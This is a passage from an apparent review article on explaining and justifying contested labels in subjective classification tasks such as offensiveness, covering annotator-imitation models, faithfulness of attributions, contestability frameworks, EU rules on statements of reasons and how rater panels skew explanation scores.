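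The source of this improvement is unclear. The researchers froze the classifier before they trained the bridge, and the simpler generator had no connection that could alter the classifier, so learning to write reasons couldn't have improved it in either case. The simpler generator's training prompts also contained the annotators' real labels, and if the test prompts contained similar information, the scores would be too high. One reason from this generator ended with a list of the model's probabilities, which no annotator would have written.

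Sarumi and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well the generated text matches the annotator's text, not how well it matches the model's computation. With the bridge, the reason could reflect what produced the label, but the generator could still ignore most of what the bridge supplies. One way to check would be to keep the sentences the same, substitute another annotator's numbers, and see whether the reason changes along with the label.

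### Training on the contrast between annotators

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) first tested how much a single annotation reveals about its author. They trained simple classifiers to guess which of the four VariErr NLI annotators had written a given label and reason, a task where chance is 25%. A classifier that used features of writing style, such as length and hedging, was right 50% of the time. One that used a numerical representation of the sentences, label and reason together was right only 42% of the time, because annotations of the same sentences resemble each other whoever writes them.

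The researchers then tried to remove the influence of the sentences:

E₄ = norm(E₂ − (E₂ · E₀)E₀)

Here E₀ represents the two sentences and E₂ represents the label and reason. The formula subtracts the part of E₂ that points in the same direction as E₀, and "norm" rescales the result to a standard length. With E₄, the classifier identified the author of a single annotation about 57% of the time. Averaging 50 annotations by the same person raised accuracy to 96%. So these annotators had stable habits, but any one reason depended heavily on the sentences it was about.

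To imitate the annotators, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model on each person's labels and reasons. They then continued training with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization. It shows the model two responses to the same sentences, one by the target annotator and one by somebody else, and rewards it for preferring the target's. For entailment, the two responses have the same label, so that the model has to learn from the difference in reasons. The loss is:

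loss = −log σ(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

Here z⁺ is the target annotator's response and z⁻ is the other person's. For each response, r is how much its log-probability has risen since the fine-tuning stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

Suppose a model is learning to imitate B on the invented comment. B's response is "Offensive, because it accuses people of greed," and A's is "Offensive, because it lumps a generation together." At the start, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises r to 2 for B's response and 0.5 for A's, with β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.20. The method treats A's reason as less typical of B, not as wrong.

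The researchers also tested the method on paraphrase judgements, in which four people had rated how closely two texts were related. To find out whether individual outputs resembled the right person, they gave another language model each output next to the four human annotations of the same item and had it pick the closest. These are the results for one of their two models, Qwen3:

| What the model had learned from | Matched the annotator's label (entailment) | Traced to the right annotator (entailment) | Traced to the right annotator (paraphrase) |
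|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 47% | 24% | 24% |
| A written profile in the prompt | 49% | 24% | 36% |
| A profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 55% | 28% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning | 64% | 30% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning and contrasts | 63% | 33% | 56% |

Training on contrasts improved the imitation a little and had little effect on the labels. On entailment, though, the judge matched even the best version's outputs to the right annotator only 33% of the time, against 25% by chance. The imitation was far more convincing when outputs were assessed in groups, with a classifier giving the intended annotator an average probability of 0.87.

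That difference matters a lot for explanations, because a moderator would normally read one reason about one comment. An example from the paper suggests what may go wrong. The premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane," and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that the context doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. The model trained on contrasts generated the explanation that the context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. This reproduced the annotator's habit of looking for missing information, but the information was different. Chen and colleagues count this as a success. The explanation does imitate the annotator's style, but it gives the wrong reason for the annotator's choice of label.

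### Attributions for a classifier trained on every vote

A different approach leaves out individual annotators and trains one classifier on the distribution of their labels. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers for hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance on controversial topics, then applied attribution methods to see what the classifiers had learned.

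Training on distributions brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the annotators' on all four tasks. For hate speech, the distance between them (0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.388 to 0.052 in one of the two models tested. This is expected because the classifiers used for comparison were not trained on the distributions. As in Wulczyn and colleagues' experiment, training on distributions also helped predict the majority label, giving the highest F1 score in seven of eight comparisons.

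However, the targets may not have been plain vote shares. The paper describes converting annotations into probabilities with a softmax. Applied directly to vote counts of three and two, a softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, which would make the invented comment look less contested than it is. One of the paper's examples also has a target of 0.9 and 0.1, but posts in that dataset had about five annotators each, too few to split 90 to 10.

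The attributions reveal very little about disagreement. Muscato and colleagues show two cases, and only one involves a classifier trained on distributions. That case is an abusive message that all the annotators labelled the same way, so there was no minority view for an attribution to reflect. The classifier's confidence was low, with a probability of 0.55. Integrated Gradients and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text) both gave most weight to a swear word.

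The other case is a post that a majority-trained classifier correctly judged not to be ironic, with a probability of 0.57. Integrated Gradients emphasised "suburbs". In LIME's explanation, "fleece" and "shorts" pushed the prediction towards irony, while in SHAP's, "shorts" lowered the score. Muscato and colleagues see these inconsistencies as a sign of how subjective the tasks are. That doesn't follow, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP also give different attributions for a function that just outputs the smaller of two numbers, which involves no subjective judgement.

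When a classifier is trained on the distribution of annotators' votes, an attribution can show which words raise the predicted share of "offensive" votes, but not whether one group of annotators objects to those words and another doesn't, because the training data contains only the vote totals for each text.

### Naming what divides readers

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give each text a label, a rationale and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. The rationale has to justify the label and identify cues that might lead people to disagree. The researchers tested this method on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness.

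The datasets contained votes but no written reasons, so the researchers gave GPT-4o the majority label and the vote split and had it write reference rationales. They examined 500 of these and found that most supported the label and gave plausible cues.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to reproduce the label, the rationale and the confidence score, with weights that depend on C, the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The label's weight is C − 0.4, and the rationale's is 0.1 × (1.1 − C). These are 0.6 and 0.01 for a unanimous text, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the invented comment, where C is 0.6. The model therefore learns labels mainly from clear cases and how to describe disagreement mainly from contested ones.

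In the second phase, the model produces several outputs for each text, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Part of the reward is for the rationale, which a smaller language model compares with the reference. For a three-to-two split, the cues count for 71% of this part and the justification of the label for 29%. The rest of the reward depends on how closely the model's label and confidence match the split in votes, so a low-confidence answer that contradicts the majority can score higher than a high-confidence one that agrees with it. For the invented comment, "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 would score the full 1, "not offensive" at 0.55 would score 0.85, and "offensive" at 0.95 would score only 0.65.

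On offensive tweets, one model's probabilities differed from the votes by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.20 after ordinary training on majority labels. Its accuracy was also slightly higher (83.6% against 81.7%). Two people also rated how well rationales from all three tasks reflected ambiguity and possible disagreement. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from 2.85 for the untrained model to 3.99.

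The higher rating doesn't show that the cues are the right ones. Nobody asked the original annotators why they had disagreed, so GPT-4o's output was a guess based on the text and the votes. The linguists in Jiang and colleagues' earlier work had similarly guessed from the sentences. The instructions also required words such as "although" and "however", which can make any rationale seem to take more account of other views.

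The confidence score can also be misread, because a score of 0.6 is supposed to reflect a three-to-two split, but most people would take it as hesitation. All five annotators may be fairly confident even when they disagree about a text. In Riedler and colleagues' study, annotators who split three to two still had an average confidence of about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

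### An explanation of a three-to-two split

Each tweet in Lu and colleagues' study had five annotators, so the closest possible vote was three to two. According to *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), earlier classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.91 on the unanimous tweets in this dataset and 0.62 on the three-to-two splits. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since another five people could easily have produced the opposite majority. A user who sees only an explanation of the majority label also misses the most on these close votes.

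Suppose all five annotators of the invented comment write down their reasons. D writes that it is ordinary teasing between generations, and E writes that it sounds like a parody of how older people talk. An explanation of the split might then read:

> Three of five annotators called this comment offensive. A objected to the generalisation about an age group, B to the accusation of greed, and C to both. D saw it as harmless teasing. E took it for a parody and might answer differently after seeing the rest of the thread.

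The explanation contains five positions, compared with two in the vote. It also separates D's disagreement from E's. D and A understand the comment in the same way but differ about how much it matters, so more context probably won't resolve their disagreement. E has read the comment differently. Schouten and colleagues have a useful category here for disagreements that follow from an earlier one. If E thinks the comment mocks older people, E will also give different answers about who is being insulted and what they are accused of. Listing these as three disagreements would overstate how far E is from the others.

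This explanation only reports what five people wrote, so writing it doesn't require a model. It also doesn't explain the classifier that gave the comment a probability of 0.62, which never received D's and E's votes. Explaining disagreement over a comment that nobody has annotated does require a model, and every clause of the explanation is then a prediction. "B objected to the accusation of greed" would have to become "B would probably object", and users would need to know how often such predictions are right.

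### Stereotypes and caricatures

A model given little information about B may rely on what it has learned about people like B. If it is told only that B is 63, it might write that older people value hard work and resent those who expect things for nothing. Even if many people that age hold this view, B might hold the opposite one.

Sarumi and colleagues' system uses demographic details, but its four annotators were three Chinese master's students and a German postdoctoral researcher, so anything it learned about Germans came from one man. The researchers note that he was the oldest and most highly educated of the four and that the simpler version of their system predicted him best, but they rightly decline to draw conclusions from this. Larger datasets often lack the information needed to separate cultural from individual differences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges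 that its analysis can't determine whether HateXplain annotators applied different thresholds because of their cultural backgrounds or individual quirks.

Chen and colleagues learn from each person's past annotations instead of demographic details, partly because descriptions of social groups tend to produce stereotypes. Their method needs hundreds of annotations per person, so it wouldn't work for somebody who had labelled only a few comments. It also rewards whatever sets one annotator apart, which can exaggerate those differences until a model is easier to recognise as B than B is. Chen and colleagues warn that this wouldn't make the model more authentic, and they advise against using these models to impersonate people or to replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

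One test for stereotyping would be to have the model generate reasons for two annotators of the same age, gender and background who have given different reasons in the past. If it gives both of them the same reasons, it is probably describing their group.

### Faithful to the annotator or to the model

An explanation such as "B would object to the accusation of greed" can be wrong in two ways. B might have a different objection, or the model might have predicted B's label for some other reason, such as B's tendency to call most comments offensive. The studies that generated reasons tested how closely the reasons resembled human writing or how highly readers rated them. These tests measure whether the reasons are plausible, and at best whether they match what the annotator would write, but not whether they are faithful to the model.

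A more direct test would be to change the comment to "Some people want everything for free," which keeps only what B objected to. If the reasons generated for A and B reflect how the model predicts their labels, the model should become much less likely to predict "offensive" for A, while its prediction for B should change little. If both predictions fall by the same amount, the model isn't distinguishing A from B in the way the reasons describe. A tester could then ask the real A and B about the edited comment to check whether the model is also right about them.

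Even if an explanation of the split passed all these tests, a moderator would still have to decide whether to remove the comment. Knowing that D sees teasing where A sees an insult doesn't determine whose judgment the moderator should follow.

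## Whether an explanation can justify a contested decision

Suppose a platform removes the comment "Your generation wants everything for free" because its classifier gave the comment a 0.62 probability of being offensive, and the platform removes anything above 0.5. When the author asks why, the platform replies that the words "Your generation" raised the score most. If the attribution is faithful, the reply correctly explains the model's output. But the author wanted to know whether the removal was right, and the platform hasn't given a reason why those words should get a comment removed.

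### Two kinds of answer

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Henin and Le Métayer distinguish explanations from justifications. In their view, an explanation is descriptive, concerns only the system, and transfers knowledge about how it works. A justification is normative and has to refer to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm, by which people can judge the outcome.

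Tajouri and colleagues keep the distinction, but they don't think a justification needs an external norm, and they think its purpose is to win the recipient's agreement. A platform could appeal to technical standards, to legal or moral norms, to values the author already holds, or to whatever arguments hold up in a discussion with the author. The justification succeeds if, on reflection, the author can endorse the reasons for a decision that went against them.

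Other definitions tie justification to correctness. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites one in which a justification shows why we should believe a prediction is correct. Muralidharan and Savulescu define an algorithm's justifiability as its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. Such definitions work for a tumour classifier but not for a fully subjective label, because there is no correct decision to understand.

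Tajouri and colleagues avoid this problem, since reasons can make a decision acceptable without making it correct. But if the test is whether the author agrees, a platform can pass it by giving whatever reasons the author is likely to accept. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but this claim may hide a wish to exclude poorer applicants. They call such a justification strategic.

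### Why a faithful explanation is not enough

The argument that a faithful explanation never justifies a decision by itself has four premises:

1. A faithful explanation states what moved the model to its output.
2. A justification also needs a standard under which those features warrant the decision.
3. The model does not supply that standard.
4. In subjective tasks, people dispute the standard itself.

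The conclusion follows from the first three. The fourth means that even adding a standard may not end the dispute.

A faithful explanation, by definition, states what caused the model's prediction. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) doubt that post-hoc methods can provide one. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. An explanation should supply motivating reasons, but they argue that LIME and SHAP supply normative reasons at most, because both methods fit a simple account to a prediction after the fact. This seems too harsh on an attribution that correctly predicts how deleting a word affects the model's output. If they are right, though, the platform is worse off, because it has neither a justification nor a true account of what its classifier did.

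Justifying a decision takes a standard as well as facts. People who agree that the comment contains "Your generation" can still disagree about whether to remove it. Bayamlioglu, citing the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, points out that facts alone do not provide reasons for action. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) notes that a reason in law typically cites a rule or principle broader than the decision it supports. If the platform removes the comment because people should not insult an age group, it also has to remove similar comments about pensioners. Tajouri and colleagues' view that a justification needs no external norm is compatible with this, because the values of the person giving the justification are also a standard.

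A stronger objection is that people accept many things without knowing how they work. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people trust because of the testing and institutions behind it, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. But reliability has to be measured against a standard. Patients can tell whether their pain has gone, whereas a classifier's accuracy on offensiveness is the share of comments on which it matched the stored labels. Anyone who rejects those labels has little reason to treat that accuracy as evidence of reliability.

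A good record also supports only the general use of a model, not each decision it makes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the argument for general use, which experts must make on behalf of everyone the model affects. A platform could have an excellent case for using its classifier and still be unable to defend removing a particular comment.

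The platform would have to adopt and defend any standard that a model supplied. The model learned from people's judgements, and a language model can even write, "Comments should not lump a whole age group together," but the fact that a model generated a standard is not a reason to accept it. The platform also chose the cut-off. Nothing in the classifier's weights determines whether to remove comments at 0.5 or at 0.7.

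*Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) describes a hypothetical system that makes moral decisions by act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences for overall welfare. Somebody who rejects that kind of moral reasoning has grounds to resist the system's explanation, even if it is accurate. Somebody who disagrees with a model's standard for offensiveness can likewise have grounds to resist its explanation. But people often go along with rules they would have written differently, so a disputed standard may still justify a decision.

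### What a published rule can settle

Suppose the platform had published a rule against attributing bad traits to people because of their age. It could then point out that the comment accuses a generation of greed, which the rule forbids. As with prescriptive annotation, people could check the judgement against the rule.

This is close to the justification that *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) calls for in consumer credit, which would give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. The paper describes mathematical formulas and numerical weights as useless to the consumer. A moderator could write such a justification for removing the comment without looking at the classifier.

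It would justify the claim that the comment broke the rule. Whether that satisfies anyone depends on what they are disputing. In France, for example, school-leavers have applied to university since 2018 through a system called Parcoursup, which its designers consider fully compliant with the law. Tajouri and colleagues report that rejected applicants mostly don't contest its legality, but believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. Defending the system's legality doesn't address that belief. Similarly, D could accept that the comment breaks the platform's rule but object that the rule is bad.

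Views also differ on whether the platform must have relied on the rule when it made the decision. Tajouri and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design. Courts can be stricter. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what records of decisions should contain, describes how US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. One purpose of this limit is to spare people from having to contest reasons that keep changing.

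The same worry applies to platforms, even though they are not government agencies. If a platform can remove a comment first and look for a suitable rule later, the author never knows which reason to challenge. A faithful attribution is a partial check on this. If the classifier had relied on "for free", its output would have matched the rule about age only by coincidence, and the platform could not honestly present the removal as an application of that rule.

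### What a fair procedure can settle

People who disagree about whether a comment is harmful may still agree on how to decide whether to remove it. A platform could send borderline removals to a panel of users chosen at random, let the comment's author respond first, and allow an appeal. D might lose the vote and still think the comment harmless, but accept that the platform was entitled to remove it.

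Babic and colleagues describe something similar in American federal courts. An appeals judge checks the trial judge's decision for errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound. The appeals judge does not normally try to discover the trial judge's true motives, or replace the trial judge's view of a witness's credibility with their own. They can uphold a decision even if another judge could reasonably have decided differently.

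Political philosophy offers a reason to prefer procedural justifications for contested decisions. Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to somebody, and possibly face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. Huang and Grote quote its requirement that decisions be justifiable by common principles, not by controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. The claim that lumping an age group together is offensive is controversial. Sending borderline cases to a panel under published rules has a better chance of being a common principle, although people can reasonably reject procedures too.

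The majority vote behind the training labels was not a procedure of this kind, because the five annotators were labelling data and had no authority to decide what people may post. Nobody votes on a new comment; the classifier only predicts its label.

Equal treatment is not enough to justify a decision either. Before Parcoursup, some oversubscribed French courses often drew lots between candidates of equal merit. This treated them equally, but France's highest administrative court stressed in December 2017 that the practice had no legal basis.

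Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, argue that people need a way to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing the challenge, as well as an explanation. They cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many found no instructions for appealing or never received a response, and some platforms had no review process.

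### Explanations that defeat a justification

An explanation that can't justify a decision may still show that a proposed justification fails. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors appropriately, but it also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the system less.

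They use the example to show that understanding a system is not enough reason to trust it. The example also shows why understanding matters, which is harder to reconcile with their claim that a justifiable model doesn't need an explanation. An audit of outcomes might have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to compare drivers of red sports cars with other drivers.

Suppose the platform's classifier also receives information about the author's phone, and deleting the fact that the phone is cheap lowers the probability of "offensive" from 0.62 to 0.35, enough for the comment to have stayed up. All five annotators can agree that the price of a phone is no reason to remove a comment, even though they disagree about whether this comment is offensive. Rejecting a justification therefore takes less agreement than providing one, because people only have to agree that one ground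 is unacceptable, not on which grounds would be sufficient.

This is probably the most valuable use of a faithful explanation in a contested case, but showing that the original grounds fail may not reverse the removal. The platform could run the classifier again without the phone data and reach the same result, or a moderator could find that the comment breaks the published rule anyway.

An unfaithful explanation could also hide the problem by attributing the decision entirely to "Your generation". *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that organisations can try to discourage people from contesting an unjustifiable decision by offering a seemingly rational basis for it.

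### Four levels of contestability

A counterfactual explanation might show a commenter that their comment would have stayed up if it had opened with "Some people want". Huang and Grote call this recourse, because it helps a person get a better decision next time. Contesting means trying to overturn the decision already made. Using the suggested wording gets a comment published, but it doesn't help the commenter show that the platform was wrong to remove the original.

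Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what a person would have to show. Their main example is a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. They define three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the actual label y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise.
- The *epistemically correct* decision depends on p(x), the true probability that y is 1 given the applicant's features x. The bank should lend if p(x) is above its chosen threshold τ.
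- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of that probability, and the features the bank has on record, which may contain errors.

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own principles, whether or not anyone else accepts them. Comparing the decisions gives four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that can support it |
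|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the actual label | Overruling evidence the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what the person's features warrant | Incorrect features on record, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | A decision is wrong for some case close to this one | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
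| Somewhere inaccuracy | A probability is wrong for some case close to this one | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

(An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same.)

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations reach only the two lowest levels, even with help from human intuitions. Suppose the commenter learns that the classifier would have allowed "Some people want everything for free," and thinks the two comments are so similar that the platform should treat them alike. If that intuition is correct, the classifier is wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake might be allowing the edited comment, in which case the original deserved removal. The intuition could also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two loan applicants aged 17 and 18, who are nearly identical but differ in legal capacity.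 Under a rule about age groups, the difference between "Your generation" and "Some people" could matter just as much.

LIME provides even weaker grounds. Suppose it shows that the word "everything" lowers the probability of the label "offensive", while the author is sure that a sweeping word can only make an accusation worse. If the author is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, some probability in the neighbourhood must be wrong, but it may be wrong by too little to change any decision. The proofs cover three explanation methods, each paired with one kind of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for other methods, but they haven't proved it.

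Disagreement between models reaches a higher level because it concerns the comment itself, not its neighbours. Suppose the platform trains ten models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and seven would remove the comment while three would keep it. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the ten models are wrong. The smaller group's share therefore estimates a lower limit on the probability that a model from this process makes the wrong decision in this case. In the experiment with 100 equivalent models, the 57 to 43 split on one opinion article gives an estimated limit of 43%.

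The calculation assumes that the recorded features are accurate and that the platform has no good reason to prefer the model it deployed. It doesn't show which group of models is right. A 30% chance of error seems a strong reason to have a person review the removal but a weaker reason to reverse it automatically.

The other kinds of evidence are more familiar. The platform may have cut off half the comment or attached it to the wrong thread, and the classifier might have decided differently with the correct input. Overruling evidence is relevant information that the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce early drafts, and the comment's author could show that it was a parody, as E suspected. In practice, a person has to assess such evidence because the platform has no model that takes it into account.

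### What remains without an actual label

The top level works for loans and cheating because those decisions depend on a fact, such as whether the applicant would repay or whether the student cheated. If "offensive" is fully subjective, no such fact exists, and nobody can show that the removal was based on a mistake about it. The next level down has the same problem, because p(x) is the probability of that same label.

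A platform can restore both levels by defining y as something factual, such as whether the comment breaks the published rule. It could also define y as the majority verdict of five people drawn at random from a stated population. If 60% of that population would call a comment offensive, p(x) is about 0.68, by the earlier calculation for panels of five. Removal is then the epistemically correct decision at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. An author who fails to overturn the classifier's estimate could therefore still win by persuading the platform to raise its threshold to 0.7.

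Freiesleben and colleagues treat the threshold as an ethical choice for the decision-maker. They acknowledge that people can challenge such choices and the principles behind them, for example by arguing that a school should not penalise the use of AI in exams, but they deliberately leave those challenges out of their framework. This is reasonable for loans, because most applicants accept that banks should lend to people who will repay. But disputes about offensiveness are often mainly about the principle. D's objection that teasing between generations is harmless does not fit any of the four levels.

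It would not show up as disagreement between models either. If all ten models would remove the comment, the lower limit is zero, no matter how many people agree with D.

Even when there is no actual label, the author can contest the removal by showing that the platform worked from the wrong text, misapplied its rule, skipped a step in its procedure or relied on something irrelevant. Evidence can support or refute each of these claims. To dispute the rule itself, the author needs reasons that might persuade someone with the authority to change it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

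### Counterfactuals "justified" by training data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, use "justified" in a narrower, technical sense. A classifier gives an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike its training data, so a counterfactual may come from a region where the output is arbitrary. A doctor would have little use for an explanation based on a patient unlike any real case.

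Their test checks whether the counterfactual e is connected to a training example a. The classifier must have predicted a correctly and give e the same label, and the label must stay the same along some continuous path from e to a. Because nobody can check every point on a path, the researchers use a chain of artificial examples, each within a small distance ε of the next.

The researchers tested classifiers on small tables of numbers, including data on house prices and criminal reoffending. Between 29% and 81% of the cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The researchers then ran three existing methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals these methods produced were justified, depending on the method and dataset. The test would have to be adapted for text,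 because no continuous path of readable sentences connects "Your generation" to "Some people".

The test catches a real fault, but it does not justify a decision in the ordinary sense. "Correctly predicted" means that the prediction matches the stored label. Suppose the counterfactual "Some people want everything for free" counts as justified only because of one training comment, which annotators labeled "not offensive" by three votes to two. If one of the three had voted differently, the stored label would have been "offensive". The classifier's prediction for that comment would then count as a mistake, and the counterfactual would no longer be justified, even though the classifier and both comments were unchanged.

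A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Laugel and colleagues point out that it never produces unjustified counterfactuals. That would be true even if someone had assigned the training labels by tossing a coin, because the classifier would still reproduce each label and extend it to nearby inputs. A justified counterfactual therefore has support in the training data, but the labels in that data may not be a good basis for a decision.

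### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes lists what the statement must contain, and most of it is outside the scope of an attribution:

| Required content | For the removed comment | What an attribution could add |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant | Permanent removal in all countries | Nothing |
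| The facts and circumstances relied on | The text, and any complaint about it | Which words raised the score |
| Whether the platform used automated means | A classifier flagged the comment | Nothing |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | The rule about age groups, and the accusation of greed | Words to which the rule might apply |
| The possibilities for redress | How to appeal | Nothing |

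The duty to say why the content falls under the ground comes closest to requiring a justification. The platform must connect the comment to a standard, but it does not have to defend the standard. The list also does not include how close the decision was, so the platform could omit that two of five annotators would have kept the comment.

Platforms may not be doing even this much. Brandes examined 25 statements, each from a different platform, in the European Commission's public database. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding. The database also excludes personal data, so some users may have received fuller statements than the public versions.

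Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a decision, but only if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Having one comment removed probably doesn't qualify, though losing an account that someone relies on for income might.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. People affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The comment's removal would not normally qualify, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing but not content moderation. Decisions based on other subjective labels could qualify, for example if an employer rejected an applicant because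 a classifier rated the cover letter "unenthusiastic".

That applicant would probably have to wait. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for the others. It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed Article 86, but the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so relying on it before December 2027 would be unwise.

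Even then, the employer might not have to defend the standard. Tajouri and colleagues observe that the Act never defines "explanation" or uses the word "justification". An employer could perhaps comply by disclosing that a low score for enthusiasm led to the rejection, without saying why enthusiasm should decide who gets the job.

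## How to judge explanations of subjective decisions

Studies often ask people to score explanations from 1 to 5 and report the average. If the label is subjective, that average mixes what the raters think of the explanation with what they think of the label. An evaluator can separate the two by following these steps:

1. State which question the explanation answers, and about which model or group of people.
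2. Choose a test that fits that question.
3. Keep every annotator's label and reasons, as well as any majority version.
4. Ask each rater to label the input before they see the model's label or the explanation.
5. Report scores separately for raters who share the model's label and raters who don't, as well as overall.
6. Compare the scores with how far people agree with each other.

The choice of test depends on what somebody claims for the explanation:

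| Claim about the explanation | Tests that fit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It shows how the model reached its output | Deletion tests, hidden-cue tests, asking readers to predict the model's next output | The model turns out to respond to something else |
| It shows why certain people give the label | Comparison with those people's reasons, or asking them about an edited comment | They keep their label after the supposed reason has gone |
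| It justifies the decision | Comparison with the published rule and procedure | The rule doesn't cover the comment |
| It helps people do a job | Speed and decisions with and without it | An uninformative explanation helps just as much |

Researchers sometimes choose a test that doesn't fit what they want to measure. Muscato and colleagues asked their five raters to judge faithfulness from the post, the highlighted words and the predicted label. For the sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the scores were 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The researchers suggested that raters consider whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words, which they could have checked by running the classifier on the post with those words removed. They also didn't ask for the raters' own labels, so we can't tell whether the low scores came from people who disagreed with the prediction.

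### One explanation, several averages

Suppose raters score the attribution that explains "offensive" by highlighting "Your generation". Those who also call the comment offensive give it 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those who don't give it 2.1. The overall average depends on how many of each are on the panel:

6 to 4: 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 3.36

8 to 2: 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 3.78

The explanation is the same and no rater has changed their mind. If only four of the ten raters shared the model's label, the average would be 2.94. That could matter in an evaluation like *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which had people rate explanations of a football model and classed any that averaged below 3 as low quality. By that rule, this attribution would pass with one panel and fail with another.

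Differences in panel makeup can even reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose another method's explanation scores 4.0 with raters who share the label and 1.9 with those who don't. It is worse in both groups, but a panel with eight raters who share the label and two who don't would give it 3.58, which beats the 3.36 that the better explanation got from a panel split 6 to 4. Such imbalances are common in small studies. If 60% of the population would call the comment offensive, about one in six random ten-person panels would include at least eight people who do.

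Reporting 4.2 and 2.1 separately avoids the problem. An evaluator who needs a single figure can weight the two scores to match a stated population.

The gap of 2.1 points may arise because raters who reject the label mark the explanation down for it, because they score everything more harshly, or because the explanation fits one group's reasons better. A useful control is to have similar raters score randomly highlighted words. If raters who agree with the label give the random words 3.6 and the others give them 1.5, the gap is unchanged and the attribution has added 0.6 points in each group. If the others give the random words 2.1, the attribution has added nothing for them.

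Raters have to give their own label before they see the explanation, because the explanation can change it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters initially share the model's label and 40 don't. The explanation persuades ten of the 40, who rate it 3.6 on average, while the other 30 rate it 1.6 on average. The average rating from all 40 is 2.1. If raters are grouped by their later views instead, the average among those who disagree is only 1.6, because the ten who were persuaded are counted with those who agree.

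The wording of the question can also make raters' judgments of an explanation depend on whether they agree with the label. *RORA* (2024) told raters that an explanation supports a label if, among other things, reading it increases their belief that the answer is correct. That is reasonable when there is a correct answer. But D could think it sensible for somebody to object to "Your generation" and still not believe that the comment is offensive. It would be better to ask D whether people who find the comment offensive might give the highlighted words as a reason.

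### Evidence of belief bias

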